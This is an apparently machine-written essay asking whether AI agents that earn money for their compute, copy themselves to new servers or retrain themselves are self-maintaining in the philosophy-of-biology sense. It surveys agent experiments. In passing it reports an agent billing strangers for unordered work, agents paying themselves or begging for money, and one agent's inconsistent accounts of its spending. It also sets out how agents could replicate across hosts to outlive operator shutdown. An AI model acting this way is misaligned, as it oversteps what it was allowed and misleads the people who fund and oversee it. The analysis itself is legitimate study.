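# Are AI agents that pay for their own compute or retrain themselves self-maintaining?

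## Self-maintenance in organisms, and the parts of an AI agent

In the philosophy of biology, a system is self-maintaining when its activity contributes to the conditions that activity needs to continue. Living things are the standard case. Some philosophers and theoretical biologists, in a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant and the physiologist Claude Bernard, have used the idea to explain why organisms have goals and why their parts have functions. On their view, called the organizational account, a part has a function when it helps maintain an organization that in turn maintains the part.

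Some AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, now earn money to pay for their computing, rent and manage their own servers, or change the numbers inside their own neural networks. These programs also seem to do things that keep them going, which raises the question of whether the organizational account, which its proponents developed for cells and animals, applies to them too.

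### Flames and cells

Most objects, such as a rock or a hammer in a drawer, persist without any activity. Other things exist only while energy and matter pass through them, and physicists call the simplest of these dissipative structures. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009), one of the main statements of the organizational account, begins with the example of a layer of liquid over a heat source. Under gentle heat the liquid looks uniform. Once the heating passes a certain threshold, billions of molecules move together to form hexagonal cells, each turning the opposite way from its neighbours. The pattern disappears when the heat is removed.

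A candle flame shows the loop more plainly, because it produces the conditions it needs to keep burning. Its heat vaporizes fresh wax and keeps the temperature above the point at which wax vapour burns. The heat also makes the air rise, which draws in oxygen and carries off the waste gases. Mossio and colleagues, who take the example from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, note that the flame's activity is necessary for the flame to exist but not sufficient. Someone had to make the wick and light it, and the wax eventually runs out.

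A living cell also depends on a flow, of nutrients instead of wax, but it makes the parts that handle the flow. Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, explains that it has to because those parts do not last. Proteins break down on their own, or lose their working shape when the temperature or acidity changes, so a cell that stopped building would soon have no machinery left. The cell uses energy and material from food to make enzymes, the proteins that steer its chemical reactions, and those reactions produce more enzymes, among other things. It also builds its own membrane, which keeps the chemicals inside concentrated enough for the building to continue. Bich describes this arrangement as open because matter and energy come from outside, and closed because the cell itself makes the components that use them. Organisms can hardly pause this work, and even bacterial spores, which come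 closest, shut down only in part.

Cells also adjust what they do. The bacterium *Synechococcus* lives by photosynthesis, which gives off oxygen, but oxygen poisons an enzyme it needs to capture nitrogen. So it photosynthesizes by day and captures nitrogen by night, using an internal clock to keep time. Bich considers this kind of regulation as much a part of self-maintenance as the production of parts.

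### Why a part is there, and what it should do

Biologists say that the heart is there to pump blood. Taken literally, this explains the heart by something it does, but an effect cannot bring about its own cause. This kind of explanation works for tools because a designer had the effect in mind beforehand, but nobody designed the heart. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that such explanations are sound even without a designer. On his account, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. It remained to find an ordinary causal process that fits this pattern.

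Most philosophers of biology accept that natural selection gives parts their functions. Hearts exist today because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left descendants, so pumping is the heart's function. Mossio and colleagues object that this makes function a fact about history, with no bearing on what a heart now does for the animal that has it. Rival theories leave out history and count as a function any contribution a part makes to some capacity of the whole. But a heart has many effects, including making a thumping sound, and these theories offer no principled way to pick out which effects are functions.

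The organizational account puts the loop inside the living individual. The heart pumps blood, which brings nutrients to the tissues, takes waste away, and helps hold temperature and acidity steady. This keeps the tissues alive, including the heart's own muscle. So "because it pumps" is a fair answer to why this heart is there, and it requires no backward causation, since today's beating helps explain why there is still a heart tomorrow. The same loop determines what the heart is supposed to do. An animal has to circulate its blood or stop existing, and that requirement, which no one outside the animal needs to set, is the standard by which its heart works well or badly. According to Mossio and colleagues, the conditions under which any self-maintaining system can exist are the norms of its activity.

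The flame has the loop, but Mossio and colleagues deny that its ingredients have functions, because they all contribute in the same way, whereas a cell's membrane and its DNA do different jobs. Even people who think self-production is what makes a thing alive disagree about whether a system that keeps itself going therefore has goals. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who coined the word "autopoiesis" for the way a cell produces itself, held that such systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, reply that dropping goals altogether hides a real difference between organisms and everything else.

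### The thermostat

A comparison with a thermostat shows the difference they have in mind. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the dial setting, and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. The founders of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines, defined the goal of such a mechanism as the range within which it holds the quantity it controls. By that definition, a thermostat has a goal, and so does the pancreas, which releases insulin when blood sugar rises and glucagon when it falls.

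Mossio and Bich object that the definition leaves out where the range comes from. A householder can set a thermostat to 20 degrees or 12, and it will last just as long. Nobody set the range for blood sugar, and an animal whose blood sugar strays too far from that range dies, along with its pancreas. Mossio and Bich make the same point with a knife, whose purpose is to cut, not to keep itself in existence. They argue that an organism's goal and its existence are the same thing.

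In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) also draw this line, following the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, who holds that organisms work to maintain their own organization while machines serve ends outside themselves. But they treat it as one consideration among several and doubt that it can separate every organism from every possible machine. Their caution is sensible. A thermostat could control a furnace that also drives the generator powering the thermostat. By keeping the furnace running, the thermostat would keep itself running, but the householder would still set the temperature. An AI agent that pays its own bills closely resembles this thermostat, though it has many more parts.

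### What an AI agent consists of

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of a large language model (LLM) agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, its **weights**. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training, as Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) describe it in *Transforming Agency*, starts with random weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program computes how far off the prediction was and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For GPT-3 this took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Further rounds of training, some of them using people's ratings of the model's answers, turn the result into a usable assistant.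 After that, ordinary use doesn't change the weights, which stay fixed until somebody trains the model again. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

The **scaffold**, the ordinary software around the model, handles the notes and photographs. Many engineers call it a harness, and *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, uses both words for everything in an agent that is fixed code and not weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model as doing the reasoning while the scaffold runs the tools, stores the memory and passes messages. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of such systems, changes to the scaffold can improve an agent's performance while the model stays the same.

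A scaffold does nothing until a computer runs it, and the **running process** is separate from the program file. Pirch and colleagues trace one as it handles a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The process loops endlessly, waiting for a message or a timer. When the request arrives, it combines the agent's instructions, its memory, descriptions of the available tools and the request itself into a long text, which it sends to the model. The model's reply names a tool to use, such as a weather service. The process runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends the extended text back to the model, repeating this until the model signals that the job is finished or the process reaches a limit on steps. Each running copy of an agent is called an instance. A single set of weights can serve thousands of instances at once, and stopping one instance does not change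 the weights.

**Memory files** carry information from one task to the next. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent released in November 2025, first asks its new owner a series of questions, a stage called hatching. The answers go into plain text files that record the agent's name, how it replies and its owner's preferences. Pirch and colleagues point out that such files give the agent no new abilities and only steer what the model writes.

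To do anything that costs money, an agent needs a **wallet or account**. Usually this is the user's account with some service, which the agent accesses with a key, a kind of password for programs. Some agents have a cryptocurrency wallet instead. Whoever has the wallet's cryptographic key controls the funds, and no bank needs to know who that is (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Sovereign Agent*).

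The process also needs a **host**, the computer it runs on, which may be the user's laptop or a rented server in a data centre. The weights are usually kept by a **model provider**, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs them on its own machines and charges for each use, although some people download openly available weights and run them on their own hardware. A single agent is therefore often spread over two sets of computers with different owners.

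In an ordinary assistant, one that a person installs on a laptop and connects to a commercial model, people do nearly all the making and mending:

| Part | Who makes it | Who keeps it up |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, by training | The model provider, which stores and runs them |
| Scaffold | Programmers | Programmers, through updates |
| Running process | The user, who starts the program | The host, and the user who restarts it after a crash |
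| Memory files | The user and the agent | The agent, which adds to them, and the user, who looks after the disk |
| Wallet or account | The user | The user, who tops it up |
| Host | A hardware manufacturer | The user, who pays for power and repairs |
| Model provider | Its founders and investors | Its staff and its paying customers |

Memory is the only row where the agent does a noticeable share of the work. The scaffold row is less clear-cut than it looks, since OpenClaw and similar programs can install their own extensions and even rewrite their own code. Otherwise, the agent depends on parts it does not maintain. Qu and colleagues call today's agents "resource-dependent" because they run only as long as a human operator supplies computing and access to tools. The operator can end an agent by stopping its process or canceling its credentials.

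The table also doesn't settle which of these parts make up the agent. Barandiaran and Almendros face this problem with ChatGPT, where the candidates include the text being processed, the weights that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. The problem is milder for organisms, because a cell builds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

### Three loops

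Some developers want agents to take over parts of this upkeep. Qu and colleagues say a fully independent agent would need an income that covers its costs, the ability to copy itself to new machines, and the ability to adapt its strategies, tools and code. Changing its weights would go further than adapting its code, because that alters the model itself and not just the software around it. An agent's activity might contribute to its own upkeep in any of these ways.

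In the money loop, the agent works for income and uses it to pay for the host and the model provider, which allow it to keep working. In the server loop, a running process rents another machine, copies its files and keys there and starts itself again, so that the agent outlives any one host. In the weights loop, the model trains further on its own output, or on its record of successes and failures, and this training produces the weights that generate the next output.

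Each of these resembles the flame when drawn as a diagram, and the two literatures also share vocabulary. Mossio and Bich borrow from the biologist Stuart Kauffman the idea that living systems act on their own behalf, and Qu and colleagues write that an agent able to fund itself would deal with markets and services "on its own behalf". The question is whether the phrase means the same thing in both places. When an agent earns the money to pay for its servers, moves to a new server or retrains itself, does it maintain the conditions of its own activity in the sense that gives a heart its function and an animal its goals, or is it like the thermostat with the generator, which keeps itself running to maintain a temperature that someone else set?

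If an AI agent maintains itself as a bacterium does, running out of money is bad for the agent; otherwise, it is bad only for whoever wanted the agent's work done.

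## Four tests of self-maintenance, from weakest to strongest

Philosophers who ground goals in self-maintenance disagree about how much of it a system needs in order to have goals. Some require only that the system help keep itself going, as a candle flame does. Others also require that it build the parts that do this work, or that it adjust those parts as its circumstances change. Their positions supply four tests, all of which a bacterium passes. From weakest to strongest, they are the contribution, function, closure and agency tests.

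### The contribution test

The contribution test requires only that a system's activity help maintain the conditions for that activity, as in Bickhard's example of a candle flame. In 2002 Bickhard and Wayne Christensen extended this idea into an account of biological function. Like the flame, a desk lamp glows only while energy passes through it, but it fails the test because its glow does nothing to keep the current flowing.

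Mossio and Bich describe a dispute over whether even the flame passes. Bickhard and others hold that the flame's overall pattern acts on the burning gases in a way that keeps them burning. Their opponents, among them the physicists Philip Anderson and Daniel Stein, hold that outside conditions determine everything. Given the wax, the wick and the air, the molecules fall into a certain pattern, and the pattern is only a description of where they end up. Mossio and Bich leave the question open, but they accept that if the flame does maintain itself, it has a goal of its own in the same sense as an organism, though the two have almost nothing else in common.

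López-Díaz and Gershenson consider persistence too permissive as a criterion of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably even though the norms behind their behaviour have different origins.

A flame also has only one way to keep going, whereas organisms can change theirs. Mossio and colleagues call each arrangement on which a system can survive a "regime of self-maintenance". A person who goes blind moves to a regime that doesn't need eyes, finding food and getting around by other means, but no regime lets a person live without a heart. Switching regimes still contributes to a system's own upkeep, but it takes more machinery than a flame has, because something in the system must respond to the failure of one regime by bringing in another.

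### The function test

The function test applies to the parts of a system. According to Mossio and colleagues, a part T of a system S has a function if and only if three conditions hold:

- C1. T contributes to the maintenance of the organization of S.
- C2. S produces and maintains T, under constraints that its organization exerts.
- C3. S is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it generates distinct structures, each of which contributes to its upkeep in its own way.

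A heart meets all three. Oxygen meets C1 and C3 but not C2, because the animal that breathes it doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore say that oxygen, like food and gravity, is useful to the animal but has no function in it. A heart that no longer pumps properly meets C2 and C3 but not C1, which makes it dysfunctional.

The flame fails C3 because its ingredients all contribute in the same way. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues used the word "closure" loosely, for any causal loop in which a large-scale pattern and the small-scale reactions beneath it maintain each other. Flames and hurricanes both have closure in that sense. But the many kinds of molecules in a flame don't have distinct roles, and neither do the far more numerous kinds in some chemical networks.

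A car's parts do different jobs, but the car makes none of them, so they fail C2. Their functions, in the everyday sense, come from the people who design and drive cars.

Under C1, the loop that maintains a part can run far outside the body. Mossio and colleagues allow that the heart's thumping might have a function after all, since doctors who listen to it can help keep the patient, and so the heart, alive. Likewise, a nose might have the function of holding up glasses. They call these functions secondary because they belong to a more complex regime that includes medicine and opticians, while pumping blood belongs to the basic regime that any human needs. So on this account, a system can meet C1 even if other people's work forms part of the loop.

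The account is stricter about reproduction. Reproductive organs do little to keep an animal alive, and the offspring they help create did not produce them. Mossio and colleagues accept that these organs have no function for the individual. They suggest that the organs do have a function in a larger system of successive generations, in which individuals maintain the line and the line produces new individuals, but they admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. By this reasoning, a program that copies itself would help maintain its lineage rather than itself.

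### The closure test

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give "closure" a much narrower meaning, under which a flame no longer has it. Their definition starts from the notion of a constraint, which is something that steers a process without being used up by it. Take a process in which A becomes B, and a time scale τ. Then C is a constraint on that process at τ if two things are true:

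1. At τ, A becomes B differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process at τ.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up because it is unchanged over the time the reaction takes. It is not a constraint at much shorter time scales, because it changes briefly while bound to the molecules it works on, or at much longer ones, because it decays. Blood vessels are a constraint on the flow of oxygen because their shape brings it close to every cell and does not change during the delivery, although the body grows new vessels over time. The time scale of a process is different from its duration. Bacteria can digest lactose for as long as the supply lasts, but the relevant time scale is how long they take to digest a given amount.

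The heart looks like a counterexample, since it gives energy to the blood and seems to use something up in doing so. Montévil and Mossio count the chemical energy stored in the heart muscle as part of the process, because it gets used up. They count the chambers, fibres and electrical wiring as the constraint, because each beat leaves them unchanged. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, is a constraint on some processes but not others. A reaction that draws on its energy consumes it, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. But cells recharge ATP, so over the whole transfer from the reaction that supplies the energy to the one that uses it, ATP ends as it began and counts as a constraint.

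Constraints wear out, and other constraints may help replace them. Montévil and Mossio say that one constraint depends on another when the second steers a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on messenger RNA, which carries the sequence to assemble. Making the enzyme uses up neither the ribosomes nor the messenger RNA.

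A set of constraints has closure when each member depends directly on at least one other member and has at least one other depending on it, and the set cannot be split into two separately closed sets. Dependence is direct when no later step of production comes between the two constraints. Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence to exclude looser partnerships. In a group of people where some hunt and others cook, everyone relies on everyone else. But several processes come between the hunt and the upkeep of anybody's body, so the dependence on the hunters is presumably indirect, and the group is not one closed system in the strict sense.

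Under this definition, a closed set must include at least one constraint that acts more slowly than the process that makes it. Otherwise, every constraint would be maintained by a slower one, and the chain of dependence would never return to its starting point. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme involved in hardening bone, meets this requirement because bone takes longer to harden than the cell takes to make the enzyme.

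Closure does not make a system independent of its surroundings. Montévil and Mossio illustrate closure with a diagram of five constraints, three of which maintain one another. A fourth helps to maintain these three but is not maintained by them, and a fifth is produced but does not help to maintain the others. The three form the system, and the other two belong to its surroundings. A cell can likewise rely on any number of outside conditions and still be closed.

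#### Work and water

Part of this picture comes from Kauffman, who began with the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as a constrained release of energy. Hot gas that escapes into the open air only spreads its heat, but the same gas in a cylinder pushes a piston. An engine doesn't make its own cylinder, whereas a cell uses some of its work to make the structures that channel its energy. Kauffman calls this a work-constraint cycle, in which constraints make work possible and work produces constraints. Mossio and Bich adopt the idea but find it incomplete because it leaves out how the constraints depend on one another.

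Mossio and Bich need the distinction between constraints and processes to deal with the water cycle. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and lake water evaporates and forms clouds, which produce rain. Each stage helps bring about the next and, eventually, itself. The philosopher Georg Toepfer concludes that such cycles have purposes in the same way organisms do. Mossio and Bich reply that rain, rivers and clouds are stages of one process, in which water changes form. The slope of the ground and the heat of the sun constrain this process, and the water produces neither.

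Mossio and Bich grant that rivers carve their own beds, but they point out that water would go on circulating even if rivers left the ground untouched. Their argument suggests a practical check for any loop, which is whether it would carry on if it stopped affecting the things that steer it. The water cycle would carry on, but a cell that stopped making enzymes would die.

So a cell passes the closure test and the water cycle fails it. Mossio and Bich consider it "highly unlikely" that anything non-living could pass, because structures that can channel energy well enough to maintain one another have to be very complex, and they think only complex chemistry could provide them. In 2014 they knew of no clear non-living example except in theoretical and computer models such as Kauffman's autocatalytic sets, in which molecules speed up the production of other molecules in the set. They say a physical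 non-living example would lie at the edge of biology.

This is an estimate, not a proof, and it is partly a matter of classification, since anything that passed would count as nearly alive for that reason. Mossio and Bich take closure outside biology to mean closure in systems where no living things serve as constraints, so the estimate doesn't cover a data centre with its technicians. They don't object in principle to the idea that an ecosystem has closure, and a network of people and machines would have to be judged on its own details.

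### The agency test

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed the agency test in 2009. They reviewed definitions of agency from software engineering, robotics, philosophy and psychology, and found a common core: a system does something by itself, according to some goals or norms. Barandiaran and Almendros set out the three conditions that follow from it:

- Individuality. The system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
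- Normativity. This process of self-production determines what is good or bad for the system.
- Interactional asymmetry. The system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

Their standard example is a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Like any cell, it makes itself, and because of how it is made, sugar is good for it and certain other chemicals are poisonous. It changes its situation accordingly when it swims to where there is more sugar. A hospital patient in a nurse's care shows what the asymmetry condition adds. The nurse does things that are good for the patient by the patient's own norms, but these are the nurse's actions.

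Barandiaran and Almendros think that a network of habits can be a self-sustaining individual, as a body can, because people act out of habit and their actions strengthen the habits. Someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to write well because of that identity, not to stay alive. On this view, an agent could have norms that do not come from metabolism.

#### Regulation

Bich, who wrote the 2014 paper with Mossio, now thinks that closure is not enough for a system to have goals. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) argues that closure is too permissive about which systems have goals and explains too little about them. It doesn't settle whether flames have goals, and it would assign goals to ecosystems if they turned out to be closed. It also describes a system that simply keeps rebuilding itself, whereas cells adjust what they make. A cell makes ATP from glucose only when ATP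 is running low, and it never makes all its possible proteins at once.

Bich's remedy is to require regulation as well. Most constraints act on processes, but regulatory constraints act on other constraints, in response to conditions inside or outside the system. A kinase, for example, is an enzyme that can turn other enzymes on or off when a signal molecule appears. A system has goals in Bich's full sense when it has closure and uses regulatory constraints to choose among ways of staying alive. Flames fail this test because they have at most one constraint and so cannot regulate themselves. Ecosystems also fail, at least until someone shows that they regulate themselves.

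The distinction owes something to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who separated serving a purpose from having one. A thermostat serves a purpose, while a system with closure has one. Bich adds that a system with regulation also pursues its purpose, because it does different things at different times to survive. Such a system can make a mistake by selecting a bad response, and can then correct it, whereas a system with closure alone can only continue or cease to exist.

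Regulation does not replace closure in this account. Javier González de Prado and Cristian Saborido proposed in 2023 that regulation alone gives rise to goals, because a regulator selects some states over others. Bich objects that a regulator has goals only as part of an organization that it helps to maintain. The disagreement matters a lot for software, which contains many regulators, such as programs that balance loads and retry failed requests. These programs would have their own purposes on the first view but serve someone else's on Bich's.

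#### Do language models pass?

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it does not meet individuality or normativity and only partly meets asymmetry.

On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that people and their tools keep a language model in existence, not the model's own activity. Ordinary use doesn't even change its weights. On normativity, they argue that nothing the model does puts it at risk of falling apart, and that its standard of success comes from outside, from the error measure its developers chose for training. They add that a model can often find an error in its own answer when asked, but doesn't notice the error unprompted. This last piece of evidence is weak, because they also report that newer reasoning models have self-evaluation built in. Their main point doesn't depend on it, though, because a model that checks its own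 work still uses a standard that came from its training.

Asymmetry is harder to judge. A bare model only responds to prompts, but each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, and developers can build a scaffold around it. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that such additions let the system steer itself to some extent. They deny that this makes it an agent, since a system can steer itself very well toward goals that are not its own.

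Barandiaran and Almendros base their argument on a chatbot that neither earns money nor retrains itself. An agent that paid for its own servers would do some of the upkeep that they say people do for the chatbot, and an agent that updated its weights would be changed by what it had processed. These possibilities don't refute their argument, but each removes a fact it relies on. Other philosophers use the word "agent" more broadly. Luciano Floridi, for example, calls systems like ChatGPT agents, though without intelligence, because they can act on their surroundings without direct control. Barandiaran and Almendros think this definition fails to distinguish actions from mere events.

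### Do the weaker tests let in too much?

The philosopher Justin Garson argues that organizational theories assign functions far too liberally. A gas leak in a laboratory might sustain itself by knocking out every scientist who comes to seal it. Panic disorder can also sustain itself, because each attack leaves a person more nervous and makes the next one more likely. If anything that helps to sustain itself has a function, then panic disorder has a function.

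The gas leak passes the contribution test but fails the function test, because a leak does not build a set of structures with different jobs. Panic disorder is harder to exclude, because it occurs in a body that does have such structures. C1 helps because it requires a part to contribute to the organization of the whole person, not just to its own persistence. Montévil and Mossio add a similar rule that when a set of constraints belongs to a larger closed system, only the larger system counts as closed.

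A similar case in software is a pair of scripts on a server, each of which restarts the other after a crash. Each script controls the process that restores its partner and is not used up in doing so, so on a generous reading the pair meets the definition of closure. A defender could answer that a restart only gets a script running again. The instructions that make it the kind of script it is come from a file that neither script maintains. Whether the pair passes therefore depends on which features of a script count as relevant, which the definition leaves partly open.

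One response to such cases is to treat closure as a model rather than a definition. A single counterexample can refute a definition, but a model leaves things out on purpose, and scientists judge it by whether it helps them explain things and design experiments. Physicists still learn from Carnot's ideal heat engine, which nobody could build. Closure has had some use of this kind, for example in research by the biologist Ana Soto and Montévil on how breast tissue takes shape in a culture dish. Montévil and Mossio partly support this reading. They call their description of closure very general and schematic, and they say that any actual description of closure in an organism is incomplete. But they also write that they are offering only general features from which others might develop models, not a model of closure itself.

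The response is useful to biologists who want a research tool. It is less help to anyone who wants to know whether a system has goals, because Mossio and Bich claim that closure is why organisms really do have goals. If closure is only a useful simplification, finding it in software would show only that the simplification fits. It would take another argument to show that things can go well or badly for the software.

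The closure test itself is also open to objection. Garcia-Valdecasas (2022) argues in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that closure cannot identify an ultimate beneficiary, the one whose good is at stake. He adds that non-living chemical reactions that produce their own catalysts have the defining features of autopoiesis but no purpose. Bich's requirement of regulation would exclude many such reactions, but it does not obviously identify the beneficiary, whose identity matters a good deal when the system works for somebody else.

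### Four objects compared

The table applies the tests to a flame, a thermostat, a bacterium and a simple script. Each time the script runs, it schedules its next run for a minute later, so it keeps running as long as its server does. The thermostat is an ordinary one, without a generator to power it.

| Object | Contribution test | Function test | Closure test | Agency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
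| Candle flame | Passes, though some physicists would disagree: its heat keeps it burning | Fails C3: its ingredients all feed one pattern | Fails: it produces at most one constraint | Fails: it cannot regulate itself |
| Thermostat | Fails: warming the room does nothing to keep the thermostat working | Fails C1 and C2: its parts do not maintain it, and a factory made them | Fails: its parts do not maintain one another | Fails: it regulates the room, but to a setting that the householder chose |
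| Bacterium | Passes: it takes in the food that keeps it active | Passes: its membrane and enzymes do different jobs, and the cell makes both | Passes: its enzymes, ribosomes and other structures maintain one another | Passes: it makes itself, and it swims toward the sugar it needs |
| Self-restarting script | Passes: each run brings about the next | Fails C2: running the script does not produce the code or the machine it relies on | Fails: the file, the operating system and the hardware steer each restart, and the script maintains none of them | Fails: it has no norms of its own, and an administrator decided that it should keep running |

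## Earning money to pay for compute

A script that schedules its own next run still needs somebody to pay for the server. Several groups have built agents intended to earn that money. If such an agent succeeded, its work would pay for the compute it needs to keep running, much as a candle flame's heat vaporizes the wax that fuels it.

### How the loop runs

Suppose an agent sells short research reports for $10 each. When an order comes in, the agent's process sends requests to the model provider, each costing a few cents, until the report is finished. The customer's payment goes into an account or wallet that the process can draw on. The process spends some of it on further requests to the model and some on rent for its server, so it is still running when the next order arrives.

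After a sale, an agent needs a way to pay for each further step without a person's signature. Agents have trouble with banks because they have no legal identity, so Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency. Some sellers already accept it, including OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Newer payment systems, such as x402 and Google's AP2, are designed to let programs authorize payments.

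Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when it can expect to earn at least what it costs to run:

E(R) ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E(R) is the expected revenue over some period, and the costs cover the same period. C_inf is the cost of running the model (inference), C_tool is the cost of outside tools, C_cloud is the cost of servers and storage, C_tx is the fees on cryptocurrency transactions, and C_retry is the money wasted on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly ten cents a post, so the agent covered its costs only if writing and publishing a post cost no more than that on average.

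The list of costs leaves out advertising, which can be a new business's largest expense. The condition also only has to hold on average, so an agent can meet it and still go broke in a bad week. Qu and colleagues therefore expect the agent to hold a reserve.

Breaking even is a stricter requirement than the contribution test. A flame passes that test although its activity alone is not enough to keep it burning. An agent that earned a third of its costs would also pass, even though someone else would have to pay the rest.

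### Programs built to pay their way

The idea is older than today's language-model agents. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024), written in 2022, describes small programs that sell pictures to pay for copies of themselves. They run on Ethereum, a shared network of computers that runs programs called smart contracts and charges for each action in its own currency, ether. Each contract uses a string of numbers, its genome, to draw a branching, coloured picture. It sells tokens linked to the picture and keeps the ether. When it has enough, it copies itself with small random changes to the genome, so the contracts whose pictures sell best make the most copies.

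An Ethereum contract cannot start an action by itself, so the designers had theirs pay whoever triggers it slightly more than the trigger costs. Outsiders therefore decide when the contract acts, though its code determines what it does. The trial produced 225 contracts and showed that the selling and copying worked. But it took place on a test network, where ether has no market value, so it did not show whether anyone would spend real money on the pictures.

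Language models gave such programs more ways to earn. Conway Research's open-source project *automaton* defines an automaton as a continuously running AI agent that needs no human operator, with the condition "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The project's introduction raises the prospect of an AI that owns the machine it runs on. But its creator, who goes by Sigil, reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud, where the automatons run, and invites other programmers to send in improvements. So people still buy the machines and maintain the code, while the automaton pays to use the machines.

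Build or Die's *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets* describes a contest on similar terms. Each agent received a goal, a starting balance, a server and a wallet, and paid for every model call until its money ran out. One contestant, theking, offered a data service at one cent a call. After 26 days it had sold 49 calls to other bots, which comes to 49 cents at the listed price. If the buyers were also spending their starting balances, that money came from the organizers.

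Other agents ask for help. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on iLands, a network of user-created agents. Many offered to write articles for pay and stressed how badly they needed the money. One, called Yun, had received no orders in 26 days and described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". For the contribution test, it doesn't matter whether the money comes from sales or from pity, since nestlings also keep themselves alive by begging.

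### OpenLife's accounts

The best-documented attempt is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in Japan in which researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. They built the agents on OpenClaw, using several companies' models and one small model on a local machine, and gave them no task. A timer woke each agent at intervals, every model call reduced its balance, and the researchers treated a balance of zero as the agent's death.

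The starting balance was $600. No agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out, and from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. They say the agents fell short because they were not yet good at sustained work that nobody had assigned them, and because the internet offers agents very few ways to earn money, since sign-up forms, phone checks and CAPTCHAs are all designed for human users.

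The paper doesn't make clear whether these sums were for each agent or for all six, but blog posts by the first agent, sami, indicate that they were for each. In *Week 1*, sami openlife (2026) reports receiving $600 of its own. Another post, by sami (2026), counts 27 days left on the agent's third day, so the money was meant to last thirty days, at $20 a day. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, posted as samiopenlife, the agent gives its daily budget as $15. If it spends more, it stops until seven the next morning, Tokyo time. The other five agents presumably had the same terms.

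At first, sami spent 85% of its budget on routine checks for work, according to its first-week post. A timer started the model every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and each time the model read its files, found nothing to do and stopped. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agent set it.

Around day 79, sami began selling a book of its essays, *Living AI: 20 Essays*. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. At $15 a day, that would pay for eight hours of running, assuming that the payment platform took no fee and the money went toward sami's budget.

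The blog also mentions an earlier payment of $50 for building a bot called Mention Guardian in the second week. Masumori and colleagues call the book the first income that an agent earned outside any task they assigned, so they may have been involved in the earlier job. Sami earned enough from both payments for three days and sixteen hours.

The agent's bookkeeping is unreliable. A later post by samiopenlife, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, gives the budget as $30 a day, and its $2,370 total is exactly 79 days at that rate. On the paper's figures, the starting balance and allowance come to about $1,140 by day 79. If the budget did rise to $30 a day, the book sale paid for four hours instead of eight.

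The same post describes sami's failed attempts to earn money. Two publishing sites, dev.to and Zenn, closed its accounts, and a third limited how often it could post. One online market for agent labour rejected all its bids, and another never led to any work. These are the agent's own claims, but they fit the researchers' account of an internet that shuts agents out.

### Businesses with free compute

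In other experiments, people gave agents money and asked them to make more. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes putting an OpenAI model in charge of a small iPhone app for 24 hours, with $350, its own Mac mini and unlimited model calls. The agent, which the company named Saul, gained five users and no new revenue. Its one large purchase was a $99.50 campaign that paid fifty testers to try the app and encouraged them to buy it. Saul also had trouble making payments. It could not get the security code for one card from the bank's system, and it logged in to another payment service with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet.

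In a second experiment, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing, apart from $5 that one of them paid itself. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers fifty invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Most of the agents slept for most of the run, including one that slept for more than 40 hours straight.

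The agents' bank balances fell by about $360 in total, but the agents did not pay for their model calls, which cost about another $2,800. The calls averaged $400 per agent, more than the $300 each one had. Paying for them at a steady rate would have bankrupted the average agent after 54 hours, even if it bought nothing else. Sleeping let sami keep money for later, but it saves nothing for an agent with free compute.

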